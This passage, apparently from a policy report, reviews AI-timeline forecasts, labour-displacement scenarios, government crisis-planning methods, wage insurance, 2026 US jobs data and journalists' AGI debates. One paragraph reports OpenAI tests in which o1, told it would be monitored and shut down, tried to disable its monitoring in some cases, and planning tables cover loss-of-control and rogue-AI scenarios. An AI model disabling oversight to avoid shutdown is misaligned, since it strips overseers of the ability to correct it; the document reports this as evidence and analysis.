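- House prices fall more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix.
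- Labour's share of national income falls below 50% in any quarter.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier in any month.

Traders first put the chance of the Citrini scenario at about 10%, but by March it had risen to about 30%, according to Kalshi. It was still 31% in mid-June 2026, when Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* listed the contract. An automated analysis by Octagon AI that month estimated the chance at 18.9%. It is unclear how much money has been traded. Kalshi reported more than $14 million in trades by March, while Octagon AI counted only 15,979 contracts, each of which pays at most a dollar.

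None of the five conditions refers to AI. A war, a pandemic or an ordinary financial crisis could also satisfy three of them, so a labour ministry can't use 31% as its estimate of the chance that AI displaces many workers. Traders were pessimistic about jobs more generally, giving a 47% chance that unemployment would exceed 9% before 2030, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*.

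Even the events in the memo might not satisfy the Kalshi contract. Unemployment of 10.2% would count, with a day to spare, and so would the 11% fall in San Francisco house prices. But the memo's 38% fall in the S&P 500, from about 8,000, would leave the index near 4,960. That is only about 27% below its close of about 6,838 on 23 February 2026, two days before the Kalshi market opened. The result would then depend on labour's share of income or on consumer prices.

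The end of the AI investment boom could also hurt the economy. In November 2026 Le Monde reported that AI-linked companies had set off a massive American sell-off, according to a list of headlines in Svendsen (2026), *On @Intstrategist's Radar*. A fall led by the companies that supply AI looks more like the end of a boom than Citrini's crisis, in which those companies keep prospering. Octagon AI describes a downside scenario of this kind from the consulting firm Deloitte, in which companies invest too much in AI, then cut back, and unemployment rises to 6.5%. A deeper bust could still trigger a payout on the Kalshi contract without AI having replaced many workers.

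## From scenarios to preparations: triggers, emergency capabilities and help for workers

To turn a scenario into action, planners need a trigger, which is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a prepared response. A trigger lets a ministry postpone an expensive measure without forgetting about it, but it has to occur early enough to leave time to prepare. The five conditions in Kalshi's contract would be poor triggers for a government, because by the time unemployment passed 10% it would be too late to prepare. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, most firms begin automating many remote jobs in 2029. A ministry that needs two years to build a new benefits system would have to start by the beginning of 2027, when unemployment might still look normal.

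### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

In April 2026 RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people forecast AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review finds that forecasts from several methods now predict AGI sooner than they used to, but that the methods are immature.

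Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. One analysis of 95 past predictions found that experts did no better than non-experts. AI researchers know the technology but not forecasting, superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group. Tests of AI also become outdated quickly. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. After that, the best models' scores were so close that the exam was little use for comparing them.

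Small teams built the most influential models of AI timelines, and other researchers have rarely tried to reproduce them. The faults that titotal found in AI 2027's model show why independent checks matter.

Definitions make a large difference too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, so a minister who hears only one of them could prepare far too early or too late.

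Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's prose, while Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and corrected it. The errors they corrected included references to papers that did not exist. Their reliance on these companies' models is awkward, because they say that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The researchers saw no systematic bias in the models' errors, though they accept that the models may share blind spots.

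Sarma and colleagues' main advice is to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. They want governments to prepare for AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would start with futures that are plausible, serious and neglected. The researchers also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how much a particular policy would change the chance of an event. An official learns little from hearing only that the event has a 20% chance, but a conditional estimate could help the official decide what to do.

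They would have governments respond to a dangerous capability as soon as tests reveal it, even if no company has released the system. Governments should fund research and infrastructure regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive. Help for workers can wait until effects such as falling wages are visible, provided that governments have already passed the laws and set up the offices needed to deliver it.

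This last condition is hard to meet because people rarely pay for a system that may sit idle. A very fast future would also do the most damage here, because sudden, widespread displacement could overwhelm retraining and other familiar remedies, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two triggers and who would measure them

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers. If AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research, planners should revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

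METR is the obvious organisation to measure progress on software projects, but the trigger doesn't specify a success rate. The table estimates when AI would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, using the formula from METR's time horizons and starting from 12 hours in February 2026. It assumes, as METR found, that the 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Success rate required | Slowest fit | Middle fit | Fastest fit |
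|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | January 2027 | October 2026 |
| 80% | October 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |

The trigger could be met at any time within a two-year range, depending on the fit and the success rate. On the fastest fit at a 50% success rate, it has already been met, but METR's older tasks could not have confirmed this because their results are unreliable above 16 hours. The longer tasks METR introduced in November are a better basis for checking. Officials would still have to decide whether finishing a set task counts as completing a project, since real projects involve clients who change their minds.

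Only AI companies have the data to measure how much of their research AI has automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That would be halfway to the trigger if leading work counts as automating it, but Sarma and colleagues may not count work done under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

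METR's investigation inside Anthropic was more independent, but it estimated how much faster the company's models were improving, which is a different quantity. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of research work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work almost instantly, research goes nearly twice as fast. If it does three-quarters of the work three times faster, research goes exactly twice as fast. An outsider who knows only that research has doubled in speed can't tell whether AI has automated 50% of it or 75%.

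Sarma and colleagues see little reason for one company to publish such figures alone, since doing so could help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest common standards, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could help arrange. Without such standards, a government that adopted the 50% trigger would depend on the companies to announce that the trigger had been met.

They also oppose making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, and policy changed little. They conclude that governments should use indicators to organise regular assessments instead of committing to a particular response. But the same history can also support automatic responses, because milestones that lead only to discussion are easy to ignore. A ministry could compromise by automatically starting cheap, reversible steps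 such as monthly data collection, and setting a deadline for a decision on the expensive ones.

### Preparing for crises nobody predicted

A trigger is of little use if no one can respond to it. Even a government that plans can be unprepared, as Britain's experience with pandemics shows. Influenza topped its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

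In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use that case to argue that governments should build abilities that would help in many crises, rather than rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for the top few. Defence and disaster planners already take this capability-based approach. A "capability" here means something a government can do, whereas elsewhere in discussions of AI it means something an AI system can do.

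The team, from a research programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, chose four classes of danger. It described each class with three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

| Class of danger | Three questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
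| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Biological misuse | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use AI this way? Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| Cyber misuse | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

The questions keep planners from collecting many versions of the danger that worries them most. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government decided it needed. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues kept the most severe one, so their collection leans towards disasters.

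They then listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether the government would need each capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how much it would help and how much harm using it would cause. For example, shutting down computing services might contain a dangerous system but also cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on those services.

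A government can rank the results by counting the scenarios in which each capability passes a chosen rule. The team tried five.

| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
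| No substitute | helps at least partly, and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on these before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. It could now, at little expense, name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments.

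The rules agree partly because of how the team wrote them. Four of the five require the capability to help "at least partly", so they were likely to favour the same capabilities. Under the stricter decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use passed in 32%. Coordination helps in many crises but is rarely enough to end them, so a government that followed the other four rules could be well prepared to coordinate but have no means of shutting AI systems down.

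Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so lacking even one could make the response fail. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have only about a 28% chance of having all of them ready. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62%) and concentrated power (57%). It was smaller for biological misuse (38%) and cyber misuse (36%), where governments can use some existing institutions.

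These figures illustrate the method but can't justify a budget. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the ratings itself because it had no large panel of experts. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. They also leave out probabilities, which in effect weights every scenario equally, so the choice of scenarios determines the result.

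They checked their scenarios against the British government's five futures for 2030 and judged that each scenario could happen in at least two of those futures. Few scenarios fit Slow Burn, and most fit Take-Off better, so a department that considers Take-Off very unlikely has reason to discount part of the ranking. The method also sets no triggers, so a government can use it to decide which abilities to have but not when to start paying for the more expensive ones.

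### Canada's national security scenarios

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 that moved directly from scenarios to policies. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

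Their five scenarios for 2030 differ in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it and how many actors lead the field. In AI Stall, AI is barely better than in 2025, and the main danger is misuse. In Precarious Precipice, it is much more advanced but still short of AGI, and people gradually lose their role in decisions. The other three involve superintelligence. Rival powers risk war in Hypercompetition, a single actor could impose global tyranny in Hyperpower, and nobody can control the AI in Rogue ASI.

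The organisers chose these futures to expose neglected dangers, not for their likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota still argue that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They think AI progress is unlikely to stall, but note that even if it did, companies would spend years finding uses for existing systems.

Their list includes two dangers missing from the capability paper's four classes: war between countries competing over AI, and economic and military decline in countries that adopt it too slowly. The capability paper is stronger on practical detail. CIGI's response to all three superintelligence scenarios is international cooperation, but its summary doesn't identify which official would call whom, or with what legal powers. Cooperation rates highly in both exercises, but this is modest support for the idea because few people took part in either.

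Some of CIGI's recommendations would conflict without triggers. Workshop participants wanted governments to remove regulatory obstacles to adopting AI, but also to limit its use in areas such as nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure once automation passes some threshold. They also proposed that no one should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. Scientists would define the level of capability at which developers must ask permission. Because that trigger would stop development, a late or mistaken measurement would matter far more than with a trigger that only starts a review.

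### What the labour debate is about

These security exercises offer little guidance on how to help a bookkeeper who loses her job. Tawil (2026) takes up that question in *The AI Labor Debate*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and sorts the main views into three camps. The "alarmed", such as Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think AI could replace much office work within about a decade. The "patient", such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu, expect change over several decades. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes. Tawil also places Autor in this camp, though Autor considers that outcome possible rather than assured.

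Tawil finds that they disagree mainly about how soon AI will do real work reliably and how strongly it will create new jobs. Two tests show why the timing of reliable work is still uncertain. OpenAI's GDPval covers professional tasks that take people seven hours on average. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days. As of March 2026, the best system matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Newer models may do better on both tests, but the gap suggests that AI could handle many parts of a job long before it could take over the whole job.

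Whether AI creates enough jobs depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If AI doubles what each worker produces, employment holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. They might buy that much more software or health care, but Tawil doubts that companies would sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. Past automation has had mixed effects on employment. Finnish firms that bought advanced industrial machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, largely because they used it to make new products. In the United States, industrial robots reduced local employment and wages from 1990 to 2007.

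Tawil would track three groups of indicators:

- How capable and reliable AI is at real work, including long projects.
- How much the earliest adopters spend on AI and what they use it for, along with junior hiring in exposed professions.
- Whether AI is helping workers or replacing them, judging by wages, output and the skills that job advertisements ask for.

Because the Census survey mostly records whether firms use AI, not how much, Tawil suggests that the Department of Labor work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish more detailed data. He also asks researchers to set thresholds for stronger government action, but doesn't propose any.

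### How wage insurance works

Tawil recommends testing wage insurance now, along with short training courses that lead to a recognised credential. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. Suppose a bookkeeper earned $60,000 and takes a job at $45,000. If the scheme covers half the difference for two years, she receives $7,500 a year. The scheme pays her nothing while she is unemployed, so she has a reason to return to work quickly, and the payments replace part of her lost income while she builds experience in a new field.

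Tawil reports that research on workers who lost their jobs to trade suggests wage insurance raises long-term earnings. But import competition mainly hits particular industries and towns, so workers can look elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for office work everywhere at once, searching faster would help less because more people would be competing for the same openings. Wage insurance pilots among customer service staff or clerks would give more relevant evidence, since their jobs are at high risk even on many views that expect AI to advance more slowly.

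Retraining has a weaker record. The effects of one major American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. In studies, technical and health courses have done better than courses in sales or social science, but technical jobs now seem among the most exposed to AI. Wage insurance avoids part of this problem because officials don't have to guess which skills will remain useful.

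Tawil calls his proposals robust across all the scenarios he considers. They are probably worth having in each, but wage insurance covers a smaller share of workers' losses as those losses grow. The table shows two invented futures for 100 displaced workers who each earned $60,000. In the severe one, only half find new jobs, as in the British Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios.

| Invented figures | Mild future | Severe future |
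|---|---|---|
| Workers who find new jobs | 90 | 50 |
| Pay in the new job | $54,000 | $45,000 |
| Total wages lost per year | $1.14 million | $3.75 million |
| Wage insurance paid per year | $270,000 | $375,000 |
| Share of lost wages covered | 24% | 10% |

The scheme costs more in the severe future but replaces a much smaller share of what workers have lost, because half of them receive nothing. Those workers would need unemployment benefits or some broader income support, such as Korinek's seed UBI.

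High earners pose a different problem. Under the same rule, the product manager in the Citrini scenario, whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000, would receive $67,500 a year in wage insurance, more than the bookkeeper earned before losing her job. Voters might well object. A cap of $10,000 a year would make the scheme fairer and cheaper, but it would leave the product manager with $55,000, of which $40,000 would go to her mortgage. Capped wage insurance could protect ordinary living standards but do little to prevent the defaults that Citrini describes.

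### What the 2026 employment figures show

American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Employers added 165,000 jobs that month, compared with an average of 48,000 over the previous 12 months. Economists expected unemployment to stay at 4.1% in November.

Unemployment was higher a year earlier. CBS News' *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November* gives a rate of 4.6% for November 2025, the highest in four years. Korinek and his colleagues give the same rate for 2030 in their scenario of substantial change. A government that had used 4.6% as its trigger would have acted in 2025, when economists mostly blamed unemployment on tariffs and economic uncertainty, and would then have seen unemployment fall as AI improved.

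Low unemployment can also hide weak demand for workers. WPXI's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) notes that retirements and President Trump's immigration policy have reduced the number of people looking for work. Some economists think the country could add almost no jobs in a month without unemployment rising. Pay was growing at about 3% a year, possibly the slowest rate in nearly six years. Temporary factors may also have lifted the October figures. An economist in *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026) attributed much of the recent improvement to federal spending and an unusually expensive election campaign.

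Building the infrastructure for AI is also creating jobs. Spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier, and WPXI links this spending to gains in construction and manufacturing. These jobs could offset office job losses for a time, but many will end when construction does. One forecaster expects total job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because companies will use more AI.

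The figures for office work conflict. Official data show that professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 70,000 jobs in October and an average of 15,000 a month over the year before. But the payroll company ADP found that employment in this sector had declined during 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Employers also announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022 but only 6% more than a year earlier. That total covers cuts made for any reason.

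The clearest warning concerns young workers. Tawil reports that in November 2025, Stanford researchers found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT appeared. Employment of older workers showed no similar change. In an August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put employment of these young workers 19% below that of their peers.

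A relative decline can be much larger than the actual fall in employment. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, a 16% relative decline would mean that employment in the exposed group fell by about 8%. Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

Even if it is real, an effect of this size would barely change the national unemployment rate. Suppose, for illustration, that young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1% of the labour force. If 19% of them lost their jobs and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, which is no more than it has varied since March. A trigger based on the gap between exposed and less exposed workers could detect this effect, but one based on the national unemployment rate would miss it.

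These figures are the strongest evidence against scenarios in which AI has already caused widespread job losses. In the Citrini memo, layoffs begin in early 2026 and job openings fall below 5.5 million by October, but actual openings rose in September and layoffs were historically low. So far, the figures best fit the patient camp's expectations. The trouble is concentrated among junior staff, which also matches the British Slow Burn scenario.

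But the faster scenarios remain possible, since AI 2027 also has normal unemployment at this point and Transformation Economy puts most of its automation in 2029 or later. The gap for young workers justifies starting wage insurance pilots now, since they are cheap and take time to produce results, but it doesn't yet justify the cost of a full programme.

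## Journalists who ask readers to prepare, and their critics

Since late 2024, several well-known journalists have asked readers to prepare for very fast change, though American employment figures for 2026 show no mass displacement of workers. Much of the journalists' evidence came from people at AI companies, and critics replied that such articles help those companies raise money. Both sides made claims about AI's progress that readers can now start to check.

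### What the journalists claimed and asked for

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a columnist at The New York Times, interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Klein said that people from AI companies and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) gives their estimate as two to three years. Buchanan defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, wrote soon afterwards that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand".

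Casey Newton, who hosts a podcast with Roose, had made a more cautious claim the previous December in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that nobody knew whether current methods would produce superintelligence, but he expected AI to transform human life, with great benefits and great harms. He divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and sided with the second group.

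Joshua Rothman, a staff writer at The New Yorker, described two scenarios in *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, a WNYC Studios radio programme that discussed his essay on AI. He did not commit to a date. In one scenario, AI learns to improve itself and people have little chance to intervene. In the other, progress takes longer and society has time to set limits.

The journalists were clearer about the need to prepare than about what preparing would involve. Klein admitted he didn't know what preparing would mean. Buchanan told him that someone could reasonably expect AGI soon without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, by a writer who once worked for Klein, asked what policymakers would have to do if they took AGI seriously. Newton wanted sceptics to spend some time planning for a world in which AI kept improving.

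Rothman wanted parents and teachers to say what AI should and shouldn't do in schools, and he suggested a law against computers that prey on children by posing as adults. A government could pass such a law without first predicting when AGI will arrive. Rothman compared AI with phones. In 2025, his local school district was still only considering a phone ban.

### Insiders, personal experience and public evidence

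Klein relied mainly on insiders. The technology critic Max Read replied in *The AI backlash backlash* that insiders had been saying similar things for years and had little credibility on timing. As an example, Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Korinek took the timelines for his scenarios from Hinton's later guess about AGI.

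The value of an insider's forecast depends on how likely the insider would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within three years. If insiders would predict it 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, one such prediction should raise the reader's estimate to 27%. An expert with nothing to gain might predict it 60% of the time when it was true and only 10% when it was false, so that expert's prediction would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

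Klein heard the claim from many people, but their agreement is stronger evidence only if they reached it separately. Five insiders with independent evidence would raise the reader's estimate to about 65%. If they had all heard the claim from one another, or had seen the same internal tests, the estimate would stay close to 27%.

Newton gave more weight to critics who work on AI directly, partly because he had attended a conference with engineers and safety researchers. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* objects that the industry cultivates its own critics, who obscure the root of the problem. Still, insiders see unreleased models that outsiders usually don't. METR's investigation inside Anthropic partly solved this by giving outside researchers access, although Anthropic removed much of their evidence before publication.

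Klein also drew on his own experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He asked it about the American constitution and political polarisation, and judged the result at least as good as the median report his teams could produce in days. But this was one report on one subject. Read quotes Narayanan's warning that an authoritative format impresses people, who then underestimate how hard it is to check ten pages of facts. GDPval's expert comparisons are better evidence for Klein's point.

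Newton's evidence was easier to check. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, technology companies' plans to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year, and recent uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. These facts show that people use AI and that companies expect it to be profitable, but not that it will become superintelligent. As evidence of danger, he cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers gave o1 information suggesting that it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton acknowledged that OpenAI had given the model every opportunity to misbehave.

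Casey Newton's two camps left out many critics. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Gary Marcus called them a false dichotomy because sceptics like him also document AI's risks. Willison (2024) links to Benjamin Riley's alternative, which has at least nine groups. Newton published a follow-up but, according to Karpf, still considered his description fair.

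### How the 2025 claims have held up

Klein's sources expected AGI between about March 2027 and March 2028, so their forecast hasn't failed yet. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero, and that forecast hasn't failed yet either.

Later developments have weakened some of Marcus's evidence. He pointed to mixed reviews of GPT-4.5 and disappointment with xAI's Grok 3 as signs that making models bigger was no longer helping much. Read also thought evidence of a slowdown was growing. But METR's time horizon grew about fivefold in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newton's advice to plan for continued progress looks sensible in hindsight.

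Marcus's argument about reliability was stronger. He listed abilities that AGI would need, such as applying abstract rules to unfamiliar cases and keeping track of facts about individuals, and he thought nobody had found a principled way to build any of them in 25 years. One of his examples was a model that failed to multiply 20-digit numbers, which a good calculator can do. Narayanan's team has since found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years but only slightly more reliable.

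Newton noted that GPT-4 could solve problems Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of earlier models. Marcus replied that developers may have trained newer models on his published examples, and that the models often fail when someone changes the problem slightly. Testing models on new, unpublished problems is the best way to settle such disputes, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor use such problems in their tests of AI research.

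Newton called AI "real" in the sense that it could sustain a large and profitable industry. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the industry is large, but revenue doesn't show that it is profitable. Sceptics who doubted everything at once have fared worse than Marcus. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who criticises Zitron for doubting AI's uses, its revenue and the construction of data centres without sorting those doubts by plausibility.

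Marcus also argued that Klein and Buchanan had discussed chip export controls and huge infrastructure projects without asking what would happen if AGI were not close. He took Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility" as support for his argument. Klein replied by email that Buchanan may have meant uncertainty about what governments should do, not about when AGI would arrive, and Marcus accepted that this could be right. Whatever Buchanan meant, a policy that depends on AGI arriving by 2028 needs testing against a scenario in which it doesn't. The IMF's workshop nine months later did not include such a scenario.

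### Tyrangiel on jobs

In February 2026 The Atlantic published a cover story on AI and jobs by staff writer Josh Tyrangiel. He interviewed dozens of economists, workers, technology executives and AI experts, according to The Ringer's *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026). He therefore relied less on AI companies than Klein had. He quoted economists including Acemoglu and Autor, as the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *The Atlantic* (2026) notes.

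Tyrangiel warned that AI could compress years of change into months, but he didn't predict mass unemployment. In a passage quoted in Longreads' *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026), he wrote that people might be fine, or better off, if change came slowly enough and the economy adjusted quickly enough. He was less careful in describing AI's abilities. Outside the Beltway's *AI and Jobs, Redux* quotes his claim that AI can code "with the precision of a top engineer", but OpenAI's agents later succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run the company's models.

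Tyrangiel told the television presenter Geoff Bennett that economists' views differed partly by generation (Bennett and Jacobson, *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*). Many older economists expected gradual change, as with electricity. Younger ones accepted the history but thought AI would spread much faster, because it is software that "rolls itself out". They feared that by the time job losses appeared in the data, it would be too late to respond, and they wanted plans for unemployment of 10% or 15%. Their concern is a good reason to set early triggers, even for a government that expects slow change.

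Chief executives of very large companies told him that investors expected their AI spending to pay off in 2026, and that they would cut jobs if it didn't. Most would not speak on the record, so readers can't check who they were. But they were describing their own plans, which they know better than anyone. By November, widespread layoffs had not followed.

The executives' reasoning also suggests that a company might cut staff because investors expect AI to replace them, even if AI can't do the work. Many scenarios miss this danger. Karpf describes a similar failure, in which institutions adopt a technology before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to locate gunfire. Journalists initially asked whether it threatened privacy, but a later audit found that it wasted New York police officers' time. Planners should therefore also test policies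 against a future in which employers quickly adopt AI that works badly.

Tyrangiel wanted Washington to plan for these possibilities but found that most mainstream lawmakers weren't thinking about them. He advised workers to try AI and decide which tasks they would trust it with. Doing so takes little effort and may help an individual keep a job, but it can't help everyone if employers need fewer people overall.

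### O'Reilly's four scenarios

Tim O'Reilly, who founded a technology publishing company, built four scenarios from the same uncertainty in 2026, using two axes. The first combines how fast AI improves with how fast the economy reorganises around it. The second is whether companies use AI mainly to do existing work more cheaply or to do new things and serve more people. He also looks for "news from the future", meaning present events that suggest which scenario is coming.

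| Scenario | Progress and adoption | Main use of AI | A sign of it, according to O'Reilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation Economy | AI improves, but firms adopt it gradually | Expansion | Workers with AI skills earn 56% more |
| Slow Squeeze | AI improves, but firms adopt it gradually | Efficiency | Employment of young software developers has fallen |
| Displacement Crisis | Both fast | Efficiency | The payments company Block cut 40% of its staff |
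| Great Transformation | Both fast | Expansion | AI has helped discover many drugs now in clinical trials |

The first two scenarios include the combination missing from the British set, in which AI improves but employers are slow to use it. But because O'Reilly puts progress and adoption on one axis, a planner can't distinguish a future with weak AI from one with excellent AI that few firms use. A programme to help firms adopt AI might be valuable if the AI is excellent but wasted if it is weak.

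The second axis is more original. O'Reilly presents efficiency or expansion as a choice that companies make, but he also cites economists whose work shows the limits of that choice. Luis Garicano and his co-authors treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In their account, AI first replaces people whose tasks are easy to separate, and only once customers stop buying enough of the extra output. Suppose ten people write 100 reports a year and AI triples what each can produce. If customers want 300 reports, the firm needs all ten people. If they want 150, it needs only five, even if its managers would like to expand.

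O'Reilly answers that people will want different things as they become richer. He relies on Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift to work in which a human is part of what customers pay for, such as nursing, teaching and crafts. In one of Imas's experiments, exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art but 21% to the value of AI-made art. This is some evidence that people value human work, but it doesn't show that there would be enough of these jobs, or that a displaced accountant could get one.

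O'Reilly recommends adult education, basic research and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, all of which would be useful in each of the four futures. He also suggests a shorter working week, which fits the Displacement Crisis much better than an Augmentation Economy in which employers want more workers. He advises companies to pursue growth and cites a finding by the accounting firm PwC that a fifth of companies, led by those focused on growth, capture three-quarters of AI's economic gains. But successful companies may simply find it easier to expand.

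O'Reilly's signs of the future are also hard to interpret. Block's share price rose 20% after its job cuts, but he reports a warning from Deutsche Bank analysts that companies will blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. A government that used such signs as triggers for action would have to decide in advance how many it needed to see.

### Read's objection to "AGI"

In the CJR interview, Read argued that AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition. He also thought the term misleads readers into expecting a single moment when everyone will agree that AGI has arrived. In his view, AI already affects business and politics and will keep doing so gradually. The survey of AI researchers supports his point about definitions, since its median dates differed by 69 years depending on the wording.

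According to documents that Read cites from The Information, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. It gave OpenAI's board reasonable discretion to decide when the systems had reached that point. An accountant could check the profits, but they would be weak evidence of which human jobs the systems could do.

Klein and Buchanan's definition, which Marcus considered reasonable, is still too vague to settle a bet because it refers to "almost any cognitive task." A journalist could instead report a forecast that by March 2028 AI will complete half of a fixed set of freelance projects to a professional standard. The best system scored 4.17% on such a test in March 2026, so readers could follow progress from there. Read would presumably accept this, since he says journalists can drop "AGI" without denying that AI is powerful.

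### Are the sceptics in charge?

Roose complained of a "social penalty" for taking progress towards AGI seriously. Read replied that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers are clearly not sceptics, and that The New York Times had done much to drive the latest excitement. He suggested that a columnist who gets angry replies on social media could easily mistake them for general opinion. Marcus made a similar point about government, listing advisers to both Biden and Trump who took imminent AGI seriously.

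Read and Marcus are right that many influential people believed in AGI. But the journalists' complaint about preparation still holds, because officials can expect AGI without planning for its effects on workers. Buchanan had no detailed plan, and a year later Tyrangiel found little interest in Congress. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that belief in AGI can make this worse by giving governments an excuse to ignore what AI is already doing to people while they help American companies win the race to build AGI.

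### Who benefits and whether it is true

Read told CJR that journalists who announce AGI help AI companies raise money. At the time, OpenAI could also end its relationship with Microsoft once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Karpf adds that executives lose little by being wrong, since investors don't get their money back if a grand prediction fails.

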